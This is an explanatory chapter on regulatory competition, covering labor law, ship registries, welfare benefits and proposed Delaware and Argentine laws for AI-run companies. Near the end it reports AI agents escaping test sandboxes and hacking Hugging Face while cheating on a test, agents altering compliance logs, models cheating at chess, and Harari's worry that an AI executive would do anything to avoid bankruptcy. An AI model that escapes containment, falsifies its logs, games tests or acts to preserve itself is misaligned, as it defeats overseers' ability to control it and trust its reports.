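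Messerschmidt and Janz (2020), in *Unravelling the 'race to the bottom' argument*, studied the laws of 75 developing countries between 1982 and 2010 and found that more foreign investment was associated with stronger rights to organize and strike. New investment was also associated with weaker rules on working hours, contracts and dismissal, though that effect was smaller and did not appear for the total stock of investment. They cite Victoria Murillo's research on Colombia, Guatemala and Panama, three countries that strengthened union rights in the 1990s while loosening the rules on working conditions. These results may explain why Mosley and Uno, who measured union rights, found that investment helped workers, while Olney, who measured rules on dismissal and temporary work, found that weaker protection attracted investment.

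Trade can also raise labor standards. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, tested for a California effect in 90 developing countries and found that labor law tended to be stronger in countries whose main export markets had strong labor law. The link was weaker for actual labor practices. A foreign buyer can read a labor code more easily than it can find out whether a factory fired workers who tried to form a union.

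Economic theory does not settle how globalization should affect workers' rights. In the model in *Foreign Direct Investment, Global Value Chains, and Labor Rights* (Im and McLaren, 2023), governments decide how much bargaining power to give workers. More power transfers income from multinationals to workers but drives some multinationals to other countries. In the model, lower costs of doing business across borders leave workers' rights unchanged, while adding host countries tends to weaken them because each host has more rivals. Im and McLaren (2021) acknowledge in an earlier draft that the model is arguably biased toward finding a race to the bottom, since it ignores reasons why strong rights might attract a company. Their data show little effect of globalization in either direction.

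Governments have tried to set common minimum standards through trade agreements. According to Miravet and Martinez (2026), more than 60 percent of the agreements signed since 2010 cover labor issues, but it remains unclear whether the labor clauses work. They cite United Nations figures showing that compliance with labor rights fell worldwide between 2015 and 2023.

### Export-processing zones

A government can attract mobile firms by weakening a protection in only part of the country. Many governments have set up export-processing zones, where companies producing for foreign markets import their materials duty-free and often pay little or no tax. Some zones also have their own labor rules. Bangladesh barred trade unions from its zones for more than two decades after it opened the first one in the 1980s, although unions were legal in the rest of the country.

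Zones change the calculation in the two-state example. When capital was slow to move, a state that dropped its protection while the other kept it attracted 10 units of capital but lost protection worth 20, so neither state dropped it. Suppose a state instead drops the protection only inside a zone and still attracts 10 units. Only the workers in the zone lose protection, worth 4, so the state now gains more than it loses.

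| | State B has no zone | State B has a zone |
|---|---|---|
| State A has no zone | A: 70, B: 70 | A: 60, B: 76 |
| State A has a zone | A: 76, B: 60 | A: 66, B: 66 |

A state that opens a zone alone gets 60 in revenue and protection worth 16, for a total of 76. Each state does better with a zone whatever the other does, so both open one and each gets 66 instead of 70. The loss is smaller than in the original race, but zones cause a race that would not otherwise have happened.

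The damage stays small only if the zone stays small. If companies elsewhere in the country can move into the zone or persuade the government to extend its rules to them, more workers lose the protection. Zones can also help the people who work in them. Many came from farms or informal jobs where labor law had little practical effect, so they lose less from the zone's exemption than the difference between the two legal codes suggests. Zone factories also often pay at least as well as local ones.

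### How a shipowner chooses a country's labor law

A trucking company with a Delaware charter and depots in Ohio must obey Ohio's labor law. A shipping company has more freedom, because the country that registers a ship, the flag state, is mainly responsible for safety and working conditions on board. Ships spend most of their time outside any other country's territory. An owner can therefore change the labor law that applies to a ship's crew by changing the ship's flag, while keeping the same route, cargo and managing office.

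Many countries register only ships with some national connection, and may require part of the crew to be citizens. Others run open registries, which accept foreign owners for a fee. Critics call these flags of convenience. American owners began moving ships to Panama's registry in the 1920s, partly to avoid Prohibition and the cost of American crews, and Liberia opened its own registry in the late 1940s. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag, but does not define it. A registry can also do most of its business from an office abroad.

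An open registry saves a shipowner money mainly on crew. Suppose a cargo ship needs 20 people, and the owner's home registry requires a crew that costs an average of $5,000 a month each. An open registry lets the owner hire worldwide at an average of $2,000, which saves $720,000 a year, far more than any registration fee. A country with few ships of its own has good reason to offer this choice, because it collects the fee and has almost no seafarers to lose by it. Most of the crew come from other countries, such as the Philippines and India, and cannot vote in the flag state. Its government therefore gives their losses little weight, just as Delaware gives little weight to shareholders in other states.

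Ships registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands made up about 45 percent of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity in early 2024, according to United Nations figures. Traditional maritime countries responded to the loss of ships by loosening their own rules. Norway opened a second, international register in 1987, followed by Denmark in 1988 and Germany in 1989. These registers let owners keep the national flag while paying foreign crew at rates closer to those in the crew's home countries. Governments openly intended the new registers to keep ships from leaving, which is much clearer evidence of competition than a correlation between countries' labor scores.

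Seafarers from rich countries lost jobs or had to compete with much lower-paid crews. The result was mixed for seafarers from poorer countries, because open registries gave them jobs that often paid more than work at home. The worst effects came from registries that collected fees but hardly inspected their ships. Two of the largest oil spills of the period came from Liberian-registered tankers, the *Torrey Canyon* off England in 1967 and the *Amoco Cadiz* off France in 1978.

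### How inspectors in port enforce a minimum

A ship can avoid its owner's home country, but it has to enter a port to unload. In 1982, after the *Amoco Cadiz* disaster, 14 European governments signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, an agreement to inspect foreign ships in their ports and share the results. An inspector who finds serious defects can detain a ship until the owner repairs them. In 2023, just under 4 percent of inspections under the agreement ended in detention. Countries in other regions, including Asia and the Pacific, have similar agreements.

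Detention can deter a shipowner even when it is unlikely. Suppose an owner saves $30,000 a year by neglecting repairs and giving the crew too little rest, and a ten-day detention would cost $150,000 in lost earnings. Neglect is profitable if the yearly chance of detention is 10 percent, because the expected cost is $15,000, but not if the chance is 30 percent, which raises the expected cost to $45,000.

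The inspectors also publish lists that rank flags by how often their ships are detained, and ships under poorly ranked flags are inspected more often. Even a careful owner therefore loses time to extra inspections under a lax flag. Open registries that want large shipping companies as customers have to protect their ranking, and Liberia and the Marshall Islands have been on the list of best performers for years.

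The Maritime Labour Convention, which the ILO adopted in 2006, extended this method to working conditions. It took effect in 2013 and now covers more than 90 percent of the world's fleet. It guarantees seafarers a written contract, monthly pay, medical care and a passage home, and sets a rest standard of at least ten hours in any 24. Inspectors can detain a ship for serious or repeated breaches. Under the convention, ships from countries that have not joined must not receive more favorable treatment in port, so an owner gains little by choosing one of those countries' flags.

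The first four countries to ratify the Maritime Labour Convention were all open registries: Liberia, the Marshall Islands, the Bahamas and Panama. Their ships would face inspections under the new rules whether or not these countries ratified, and ratifying gave the ships certificates to show in port. The global minimum tax gives low-tax countries a similar incentive to adopt it.

The convention's protection has gaps. It sets no binding wage, though an ILO body recommends a minimum for an experienced deckhand, which was under $700 a month before overtime in the mid-2020s. Unions have won higher pay on many ships, partly because dockworkers in some ports refuse to handle a ship whose owner has no union agreement. Owners in financial trouble still abandon crews without pay or supplies. The International Transport Workers' Federation, an alliance of unions, counted more than 3,000 abandoned seafarers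 in 2024. Ships that avoid strict ports, including many of the old tankers that carry oil in breach of Western sanctions, also escape much of the system.

### When the people move instead of the capital

Governments fear losing capital because it brings revenue, but they may fear attracting people who need cash assistance because supporting them costs money. Either movement hurts the budget. In Wilson's rule for public spending, MB = MC − t × ΔK, a recipient counts as a unit of capital with a negative tax. A more generous benefit attracts more recipients, so the last term again adds to the cost of raising it.

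Suppose a state pays 100,000 poor families $400 a month each. Raising the benefit by $10 costs $1 million a month. If the higher benefit also attracts 2,000 families from neighboring states, they cost another $820,000 a month, nearly doubling the cost of the increase. Each state might then pay less than its voters would have chosen if nobody could move.

In 1969 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down rules that made newcomers to a state wait a year for assistance, which gave states reason to consider whether higher benefits would attract poor people from elsewhere. Under the main program of the time, Aid to Families with Dependent Children, each state set its own benefit and the federal government paid at least half the cost. The typical state's maximum benefit lost nearly half its purchasing power between 1970 and the mid-1990s. California tried to limit new arrivals' benefits during their first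 year to what their previous state would have paid, but the Supreme Court rejected that rule in 1999.

*Do States Play Welfare Games?* (1999), by David Figlio, Van Kolpin and William Reid, used data from the 1980s and early 1990s to test whether states compete over welfare benefits. It found that states adjusted their benefits in response to their neighbors' and responded considerably more to cuts than to increases. Most studies of factory labor did not test for this difference.

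In *Reassessing the "Race to the Bottom" in State Welfare Policy* (2003), William Berry, Richard Fording and Russell Hanson found little support for such a race. They used data going back to the 1960s to test the steps in the argument, from poor families' decisions to move to legislators' decisions about benefits.

The studies may disagree partly because they cover different periods. States could have reacted to their neighbors in the 1980s, when budgets were tight and politicians often talked about "welfare magnets", but not in the 1960s, when benefits were rising. An estimate that combines benefit increases and cuts can also hide a response that occurs mainly in one direction. The studies also differ in how much they depend on actual migration. Phillip Levine and David Zimmerman found little sign that poor single mothers moved to states with higher benefits. That weakens the usual explanation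 for a race to the bottom, but legislators can still compete to keep benefits low if they wrongly believe that recipients will move.

Craig Volden's *The Politics of Competitive Federalism* (2002) suggests how welfare benefits could fall without states competing to cut them. Volden found that states were slow to raise benefits until their neighbors did. Because prices rose every year, inflation reduced the real value of benefits in states that waited, and their governments never had to vote for a cut. This resembles the weak enforcement that Davies and Vadlamannati found, since in both cases the written protection stays the same while people receive less of it.

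In 1996 Congress replaced the old program with a fixed grant to each state. A state used to pay at most half of each extra dollar of benefits and now pays all of it, so the model predicts stronger downward pressure. Benefits in most states have since lost more of their purchasing power. But the law also introduced time limits and work requirements, and cash welfare was unpopular with voters at the time, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from competition.

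### Why the pressure differs

Ships provide the strongest evidence of a race to the bottom in protections for people. Owners moved in large numbers, governments said they were responding, and the crews who were harmed had almost no political influence over the flag states. Factory workers are in a stronger position because they usually live and vote in the country that makes the rules, and moving a factory is expensive. The evidence suggests that investment shifted modestly toward countries with weaker job protection and, less securely, that countries where rights were already weak competed on enforcement. For cash benefits, there is evidence of some imitation and delay between neighboring states but not of a general collapse, and the long decline in benefits has other plausible causes.

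Conditions for ships' crews depended on more than where a ship was registered. They began to improve when governments inspected foreign-registered ships that docked in their ports. Importing countries make no equivalent check on factory conditions when a shipment of shirts arrives. Families on cash assistance have depended on the federal government, which limited competition among states to hold down benefits as long as it paid at least half the cost of each increase.

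## Delaware's draft law for companies managed by an AI agent

People ran the companies in all four older cases. Delaware is considering a law that would let an AI agent manage a company, and officials there argue that the business will otherwise go elsewhere. Whether such a law would loosen the rules depends partly on what companies can already do.

### A company with no members

Existing law leaves room for AI managers. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent named Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff.

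In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that software could even control a company that had no human owner. He proposed using an LLC, whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. A founder would take four steps:

1. Form an LLC and become its only member.
2. Adopt an operating agreement that requires the LLC to act as a particular piece of software decides.
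3. Transfer money or other property to the LLC.
4. Resign as member without naming a successor.

The LLC would still be a legal person, able to own property, sign contracts and go to court. The software would control the LLC without being a legal person itself.

Many states dissolve an LLC that has no members for a set time, often 90 days. Bayern thought that under some of these laws the operating agreement could override the rule. He later suggested a fallback in which two LLCs each become the other's only member. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes on AI regulation, disputed Bayern's reading of the statutes, and no court appears to have settled the question. Most founders have no reason to resign as members, since they can let software make every decision and still keep the profits.

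### LoPucki's warning and a reply

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's argument but thought its consequences dangerous. American states generally charter companies without finding out who controls them, so they cannot tell which ones are controlled by software. If a state found out and objected, the company could move its charter to another state, and under the internal affairs doctrine the new state's management rules would apply wherever the company did business. States that want registration fees have a reason to accept such companies. LoPucki concluded that charter competition and easy migration make it nearly impossible for any government to regulate algorithmic control of companies. He expected criminals to benefit first, because police cannot arrest a program.

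Bayern's argument also supports a reply to LoPucki. If ordinary LLC law already lets software run a company, a special statute gives companies no new freedom for other states to match. Any race between states would have ended decades ago, when they adopted flexible LLC laws.

The reply is fairly convincing about who may control a company. It is weaker about who pays when the company causes harm, because a new statute can change who pays without changing who may control the company.

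### What the draft would create

In June 2025, Delaware's legislature adopted a resolution directing the state's AI Commission to design a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited, supervised trial in which selected firms operate under special rules. BillSponsor's *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7* (2025) records no votes against the resolution in either chamber. The commission set up a subcommittee for the task (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025). The subcommittee's draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated June 2, 2026.

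The draft would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage the AIC and conduct its business, and the AIC could own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. It would need exactly one member, which could not be another AIC, and would dissolve if it had none. These rules would block both of Bayern's methods, although an AIC could apparently own an ordinary LLC that owned another AIC.

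No individual could own an AIC directly during the sandbox trial, because the applicant must be the AIC's member and only an entity organized in Delaware may apply. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a review by the Canadian law firm Fasken, describes the member as either a company or a human, which the draft's general rules allow but the sandbox rules do not.

The member must keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". The AIC's assets must exceed its debts, including possible future ones, by a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash. It must also be able to pay its bills on time and have enough capital for its line of business. The draft leaves the Secretary of State to set the minimum.

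The agent must record each of its actions, and the member must keep the records for at least two years after the trial. State Representative Krista Griffith, who sits on the subcommittee, told Delaware Public Media that an attorney would review these logs (*Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2026). Fasken describes built-in limits that the AI would have to check before acting. Neither the attorney review nor the built-in limits are in the June text, so they may come from a later version.

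One provision would help people who sue. Many legal claims, including fraud, depend on what someone knew or intended, which is hard to prove about software. Under the draft, a court would presume that an agent knows any fact it holds or can derive, and that it intended the consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. If an agent told a supplier that a shipment was insured when its files showed that the policy had lapsed, the supplier would not have to prove that the agent knew this. Fasken considers it uncertain how these presumptions would work in practice.

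Descriptions of the draft's time limits differ because it has three of them:

| Limit | Length | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| Life of the sandbox | 30 months | When the program begins, at most 6 months after enactment |
| Each company's test | Up to 24 months | When the company receives its registration number |
| The whole act | 36 months | On enactment, unless the legislature extends it |

If the act passed on July 1, 2027, and the program began six months later, the sandbox would close on July 1, 2030, the day the act expired. The oversight committee has up to six months after the last test ends to deliver its final report, so the legislature might have to decide whether to extend the law before receiving it.

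### Who would admit companies, and what they could escape

A committee with ten voting members would decide which companies to admit. It includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court and the chair of the AI Commission. The governor or the Secretary of State appoints the other six and can remove them at any time. The Secretary of State, who also leads the department that registers companies, chairs the committee and runs the program day to day.

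The committee would normally have 30 days to rule on an application. Companies could not appeal its decisions in court, and most of the records they submit would be exempt from Delaware's public records law.

Each applicant lists the state laws and licensing requirements it wants to avoid. The committee may grant some or all of these exemptions, but the agency that enforces a rule can refuse to waive it. Criminal law, consumer protection law and liability for damages always apply, but the draft does not guarantee that labor law will. The committee could therefore exempt a company from state rules on wages or workplace safety if the responsible agency agreed. An ordinary Delaware charter cannot exempt a company from these rules. The exemption would not affect federal law or the laws of other states, and a company run by software may have few workers.

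An AIC in the trial could sell only to companies and other organizations, and it would have to tell them that it is a temporary test, that it has a liability shield and that Delaware does not endorse it. Customers would have to bring disputes to the Court of Chancery. The draft bars AICs from banking but not from other financial services, and the subcommittee says it hopes to attract fields including financial technology, education and health care.

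The committee could also make agreements with other governments to admit companies the other has approved. These agreements would spare companies a second application, but they could let a company approved under weak rules abroad operate in Delaware.

### Who pays for a large loss

For example, an AIC that orders supplies for hospitals might have $1 million in cash, no debts, and minimum capital of $250,000. If its agent cancels the wrong orders and a court finds that the AIC owes a hospital group $5 million, the AIC pays its $1 million and $4 million remains unpaid.

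Two of the draft's provisions bear on whether the member owes the rest, and they are hard to reconcile. Under the liability shield, being the member does not by itself make it liable for the AIC's debts, "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". But the member also has a duty to keep the AIC adequately capitalized, which creditors can enforce. After the judgment, the AIC would need assets of more than $5.25 million to meet the test, so the member would have to add more than $4.25 million, which would be enough to pay the hospitals in full.

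| Outcome | AIC pays ($ million) | Member pays toward the loss ($ million) | Unpaid ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shield prevails | 1.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| The duty to add capital prevails, and the member can pay | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| The duty to add capital prevails, but the member has only $500,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The hospital group would argue that the duty to add capital is separate from the AIC's debts. The member would answer that this reading makes it pay every debt the AIC cannot, leaving the shield almost no purpose. The draft does not settle the matter. Even if the hospitals won, the member might be a small LLC set up by a large technology company, and ordinary company law would usually protect the parent. The LLC would have to prove its own capital when it applied, but the amount required would depend on the Secretary of State's minimum.

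The member would also be liable to the hospitals if it had used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or had knowingly or carelessly let the AIC do business outside its stated purpose. The draft's definition of a willful violation includes conduct that the member should have known was of a prohibited kind. Under other law, the member could be liable for its own conduct, such as deploying an agent it had never tested.

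If the AIC had too little capital when the agent made its mistake, the hospitals could also argue that the AIC was merely the member's agent or instrument, though they would still have to prove it. They might claim that $1 million was never enough for a business that could cause a $5 million loss.

An ordinary Delaware LLC with $1 million would usually leave the same $4 million unpaid. It would need no minimum capital, and its owner would normally have no duty to add more. The AIC is therefore stricter in some respects than an existing form, which supports the reply to LoPucki. But an ordinary company usually has managers or employees whom a victim can sue or a prosecutor can charge. Fasken also reports critics' concern that an AI agent lacks the conscience and the fear for job and reputation that restrain people.

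State Representative Frank Burns fears that the shield will "encourage riskier models to be used". In the hospital example, if the chance of the $5 million loss is 1 percent a year, the expected harm is $50,000 a year, so a $20,000 safeguard that prevents the loss is worth buying. But if the shield holds, the member risks only its $1 million. Its expected loss is $10,000, so it saves money by going without the safeguard. A duty to add capital would correct this if the member had enough money to meet it. Compulsory insurance or a guarantee from the parent company would also correct it. Fasken raises both possibilities, but the June draft requires neither.

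### The fear that business will go offshore

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), published in *Fortune* in July, made the public case for the AIC. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay is the chief executive of Norm Ai, which builds AI systems for legal work. They argue that AI agents can already do business on their own and that a ban would fail. If the United States does not provide a supervised way for agents to do business, they write, this activity "will migrate offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure beyond the reach of any court".

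They offer no evidence of how many companies would leave. The case for acting quickly depends on this number, which is m in the two-state example. The argument also fits the proposed program poorly. A company that wants to be anonymous and out of reach of the courts is unlikely to apply to a committee, deposit capital and keep logs for inspectors. The sandbox would mainly attract companies willing to accept supervision, and many could use an ordinary LLC.

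Delaware is also competing with other American states. When the legislature approved the project in 2025, State Senator Stephanie Hansen told Delaware News, the state's press service, that it would put Delaware "ahead of other states". TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* quotes the investor Mark Cuban, who urged governors who want more revenue to let anyone incorporate using an AI agent, because "First to market makes a killing."

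Delaware would earn little from the trial itself. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, compared with $300 for an LLC, so the state would need more than 20,000 of them to raise its registration revenue by 1 percent. It would gain more if the trial led to a permanent law and AI-run companies became common. According to Fasken, the Secretary of State has indicated that revenue is part of the reason for the proposal.

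Norm Ai could also gain. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the company leads a "public-private partnership" to develop the framework for industry's involvement, and invite other companies to join. Delaware paid Norm Ai $10,000 for consulting in September, according to Delaware Public Media. Nay is not on the subcommittee, and Griffith says its work was separate from the Secretary of State's. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* identifies the bill's drafter as John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger. The firm replied that practicing lawyers have always helped write Delaware's company law.

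### Objections from law professors

In WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, Christopher Bruner, of the University of Georgia, said Delaware has no overall plan to deal with harm that AI-run companies might cause. He hopes officials will keep hazardous businesses out, but the proposal does not guarantee it. David Hoffman, of the University of Pennsylvania, called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Andrew Baker, of the University of California, expects "an overly generous liability shield" for which nobody has given a good reason.

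Patibanda-Sanchez denies that the aim is to shield anyone from liability and says the state wants to define where liability falls when an agent misbehaves. Under the draft, the AIC itself can clearly be sued, but the member's liability is unclear because the shield conflicts with the duty to add capital. Baker's criticism is therefore right if the shield prevails and largely wrong if the duty does, at least where the member has enough money.

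Critics also point to recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments. In July 2026 a swarm of agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, told WHYY that those incidents involved technical sandboxes, meaning sealed computing environments, whereas Delaware is proposing a legal one.

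Callahan's distinction is correct, but Delaware's legal sandbox depends on technical control of the agent. Applicants must swear that they can shut down their agent, and inspectors would rely on logs that the agent writes. Fasken notes reports of agents altering such logs and asks how anyone would verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence. In background material obtained by WHYY, Norm Ai's executives acknowledge that agents' behavior may not be fully predictable.

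Governor Matt Meyer thinks the state should act anyway, because the technology is coming whether or not Delaware regulates it. He described the plan as "some loose regulation because we're not really sure where this thing is going". Hansen has become more cautious since 2025. She told WHYY that nobody yet has a handle on the technology, which gives her "a lot of pause".

### Congress and the 2027 session

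James Comer, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, wrote to Meyer on October 26, 2026. He was concerned that the AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors "from responsibility for reckless harmful actions". He also warned of regulatory capture, in which companies help write rules and then use them to keep out competitors. Comer asked for documents going back to January 1, 2025, including officials' conversations with consultants and "internal AI chat logs", and set a deadline of November 9. Meyer questioned the timing, five days before an election, and said the state would wait for "the political winds" to die down.

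The letter is a sign of the federal pressure that Roe considered the main limit on Delaware, but it does not change the state's law. Burns similarly said that a federal takeover of company law could end Delaware's registration business. Congress could stop a race over AI-run companies by setting one national rule, though that rule could be stricter or weaker than Delaware's.

As of late November 2026, no legislator had introduced the bill. Griffith said the full AI Commission still had questions and had not sent the draft to the governor or the legislature. The legislature returns in January 2027. Because the draft creates a new tax, three-fifths of the members of each chamber must vote for it. Griffith calls it a controlled trial, which is why a special subcommittee wrote it instead of the council of lawyers that usually prepares changes to Delaware's company law.

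### Other designs and other states

Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib proposed a related form, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", in *How to Count AIs* (2026). It addresses the problem of identifying which AI caused a harm, since an AI system can copy itself, split into several agents or disappear. Like an AIC, an A-corp would hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, with AI systems running it and humans owning it. Victims could then sue a lasting entity without tracing one copy of a program.

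Arbel and colleagues also expect each A-corp to come to act with one fairly consistent purpose, because AI systems that control valuable property would have a reason to keep it away from other systems with different goals. This assumes that AI systems pursue goals steadily enough to respond to the prospect of losing property. Delaware's draft relies less on that assumption, because the member bears the financial penalties and can replace the agent or change its training at any time.

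Wyoming passed a law in 2021 for companies governed partly or wholly by programs on a blockchain, a shared online ledger, and several states have similar laws. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would instead bar AI systems from serving as company directors, officers or managers. If Ohio passed the bill and Delaware allowed AICs, a company that wanted an AI manager could register in Delaware and try to do business in Ohio, which is the problem LoPucki described. Ohio could refuse to recognize such companies, but it would have to identify them.

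Texas and Nevada already compete with Delaware for ordinary charters, and either could offer AI-run companies the same shield without the capital rules or the committee. Delaware would then have to decide whether to keep those safeguards when its trial ended. Foreign governments could put similar pressure on Delaware, and Argentina already has a bill for companies without human managers.

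## Argentina's bill for companies without human managers

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has advertised his government's bill as a reason for AI companies to move there, whereas Delaware's officials describe their draft law as a supervised trial. On June 4, 2026, Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, published an article in the *Financial Times* promising those companies "the most attractive legal and fiscal environment". *Milei promises tech firms new laws and 'unregulated' AI in Argentina* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026) reports that Milei hoped Buenos Aires would become for AI what Amsterdam was for the age of sail.

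The bill had reached Congress on May 29. It has 277 articles and would replace the 1972 companies law, according to El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*. Critics have focused on about ten of the articles. The rest mainly give owners more freedom to write their own rules. A company could carry on any lawful business without naming one in advance, and a single owner could form a company of any type.

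### What Milei promised and what the bill contains

Milei promised in his article that the government would leave AI unregulated. It would also create a "non-human corporation", run by AI agents or robots, in which human shareholders "may participate, but are not required", as Futurism quotes him. These corporations would pay a low tax rate, and their shareholders could choose which governance law applied to them, according to *Milei proposed to turn Argentina into a global hub for artificial intelligence* in the pro-government outlet La Derecha Diario.

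The bill covers only part of this. A promise not to regulate AI cannot bind a later Congress, and for now it changes little because Argentina has almost no AI rules to remove. The law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, mentions no special tax rate.

The bill would let an Argentine company write another country's governance law into its bylaws, whereas an American company that wants different rules for its owners and managers has to move its charter. A company could register in Buenos Aires and use Delaware law to settle a dispute between its founder and its minority shareholders. Argentina could then attract registrations without first building up company law that investors trust. The choice would apply to disputes inside the company, so it would not by itself change the law for an accident victim.

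The bill would also bar the officials who register and supervise companies from issuing rules that restrict or add conditions to what the law allows. El Día's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* reports that officials from the provinces of La Pampa and La Rioja told senators the bill could intrude on provincial powers. Some American states similarly bar their environmental agencies from setting rules stricter than the federal minimum.

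### Automated companies and DAOs

Article 14 covers any company that does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes the text, under which such a company "will be considered" automated, so the label doesn't seem optional. An online shop whose software orders stock, sets prices and answers customers would qualify if an outside warehouse shipped the goods, but not if the shop had one part-time packer on its payroll. An automated company must state in its bylaws that it is automated and put the word "Automated" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for damage its systems cause.

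According to Infobae's *Bullrich anunció cambios a la iniciativa de Sturzenegger sobre Sociedades* (2026), Sturzenegger told senators that the automated company is a subtype of the ordinary corporation and keeps all of its duties. But the wording MDZ quotes covers every type of company in the law. Computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that the text would depart further from existing practice by letting AI agents replace people on a company's board, iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* reports. By contrast, a company that only uses software to set its prices still has directors whom a court can hold responsible.

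The second form is the decentralized autonomous company, or DAO. Its members hold tokens recorded on a blockchain, and a program called a protocol carries out some or all of the company's decisions. Suppose 200 people pool money to buy and rent out solar panels. The protocol could collect the rent, pay each member a share, and buy more panels whenever the fund reached a set amount, all without a manager's approval. A company that uses a blockchain only to keep its records would not count as a DAO.

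Neither form makes a program a legal person. The company owns the property and signs the contracts, and software runs the company. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). The bill does not strictly give agents the legal standing he objects to, though the difference is small in a DAO whose protocol makes every decision.

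### The people the draft still requires

Even a DAO would need several people. The Next Web, drawing on legal analyses of the draft, lists a representative for acts that need a person's signature, a promoter to set up the company, and a compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply.

The promoter has unlimited liability for the DAO's obligations at formation. If the promoter of the solar company ordered $50,000 of panels while setting it up and the company could not pay, the supplier could collect from the promoter's own savings. But if a fault in the protocol cost customers $50,000 two years later, this rule would probably not help them.

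The owners of a DAO would also have to identify themselves. Alejandro Ramírez, who heads the national companies inspectorate, told senators that the bill accepts only DAOs willing to name all their members and ultimate beneficiaries, and that the inspectorate had worked on these articles with the anti-money-laundering agency. This seems to conflict with Milei's claim that human shareholders are optional, but both can be true if another company can hold the shares, as already happens in ordinary corporate groups, and the ultimate beneficiaries are people.

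Naming the owners helps the police and the tax authorities find them. It does not make the owners pay the company's debts.

### Harari's objections and Milei's answers

The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied to Milei in the *Financial Times* on June 8. La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* (2026) quotes the reply at length. Harari accepted that AI-run companies might create enormous wealth but argued that legal personhood would let them into financial and political systems, where they could sue people and donate to campaigns. Milei answered on June 18 in an official statement, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026).

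Harari expected AI-run companies to become experts at finding legal loopholes. He cited tests in which AI models cheated at chess when they were likely to lose, according to Ratopati's *AI Legal Personhood*, a translation of his article. Milei replied that people exploit loopholes too, that governments can close them, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after the Enron scandal. The bill would make closing loopholes slower, however, because a registry that noticed hundreds of automated companies abusing the same provision could not add a condition to stop them, and Congress might have to change the law.

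The two men also disagreed about punishment. Harari pointed out that an AI system, unlike a human executive, does not fear prison. He added that an AI chief executive might do anything to avoid bankruptcy, because it would end the AI's existence. Milei saw a contradiction in this, and argued that if bankruptcy is death to an AI, the AI has more to lose than a human executive and should be more careful to obey the law.

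Milei and Harari may each be right about a different company. Suppose a company can raise cash by hiding a fault in its product, with a 70 percent chance that the authorities find out and close it. A healthy company has good reason to be honest, as Milei expects, because hiding the fault would put its survival at risk. But if a company will otherwise go bankrupt next month, hiding the fault raises its chance of survival from zero to 30 percent, which is the kind of incentive Harari fears. Both arguments also hold only if the AI tries to keep the company running, which depends on how its developers trained it. The threat of prison or bankruptcy would not influence an agent that pursues only this month's sales.

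Milei had praised the Dutch East India Company as the origin of limited liability. In his last argument, Harari recalled that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619, built Batavia in its place and ruled an empire from there for its shareholders' benefit. He warned that a country could become an "AI state", governed in effect by non-human corporations. Milei replied that the Dutch state had given the company an army, territory and the right to make treaties, whereas an Argentine company can be legally dissolved or have its assets seized. This is a good answer to the comparison with Batavia, but a weaker one to Harari's worry about lawsuits and campaign donations, because a company doesn't need an army to sue or donate.

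Milei also doubted that AI would concentrate power in a few corporations. He expected it to make starting a business easier, so that companies would become smaller and more numerous. That might be good for competition, but a small company usually has less money to compensate the people it harms. The bill would also let single-owner companies own other single-owner companies, so one investor with 50 automated businesses could put each in its own company, with very little money in any of them.

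### What a victim could collect

Milei's strongest argument is that if an AI harmed him, he would rather have a claim against a company with some assets than no protection at all. He thinks that the more dangerous AI-run firms are, the more useful it is to know which assets are available to pay claims against them.

Whether he is right depends on who would have run the business without the new law. Suppose an AI agent that maintains computers for small businesses wrongly deletes a clinic's records, and a court puts the clinic's loss at $500,000.

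| Who provides the service | Clinic collects | Clinic's unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|
| Software with no owner a court can find | $0 | $500,000 |
| Automated company with $100,000 and a board of AI agents | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Company with $100,000 and a human director who is personally liable and has $150,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| A person trading in her own name, with $2 million | $500,000 | $0 |

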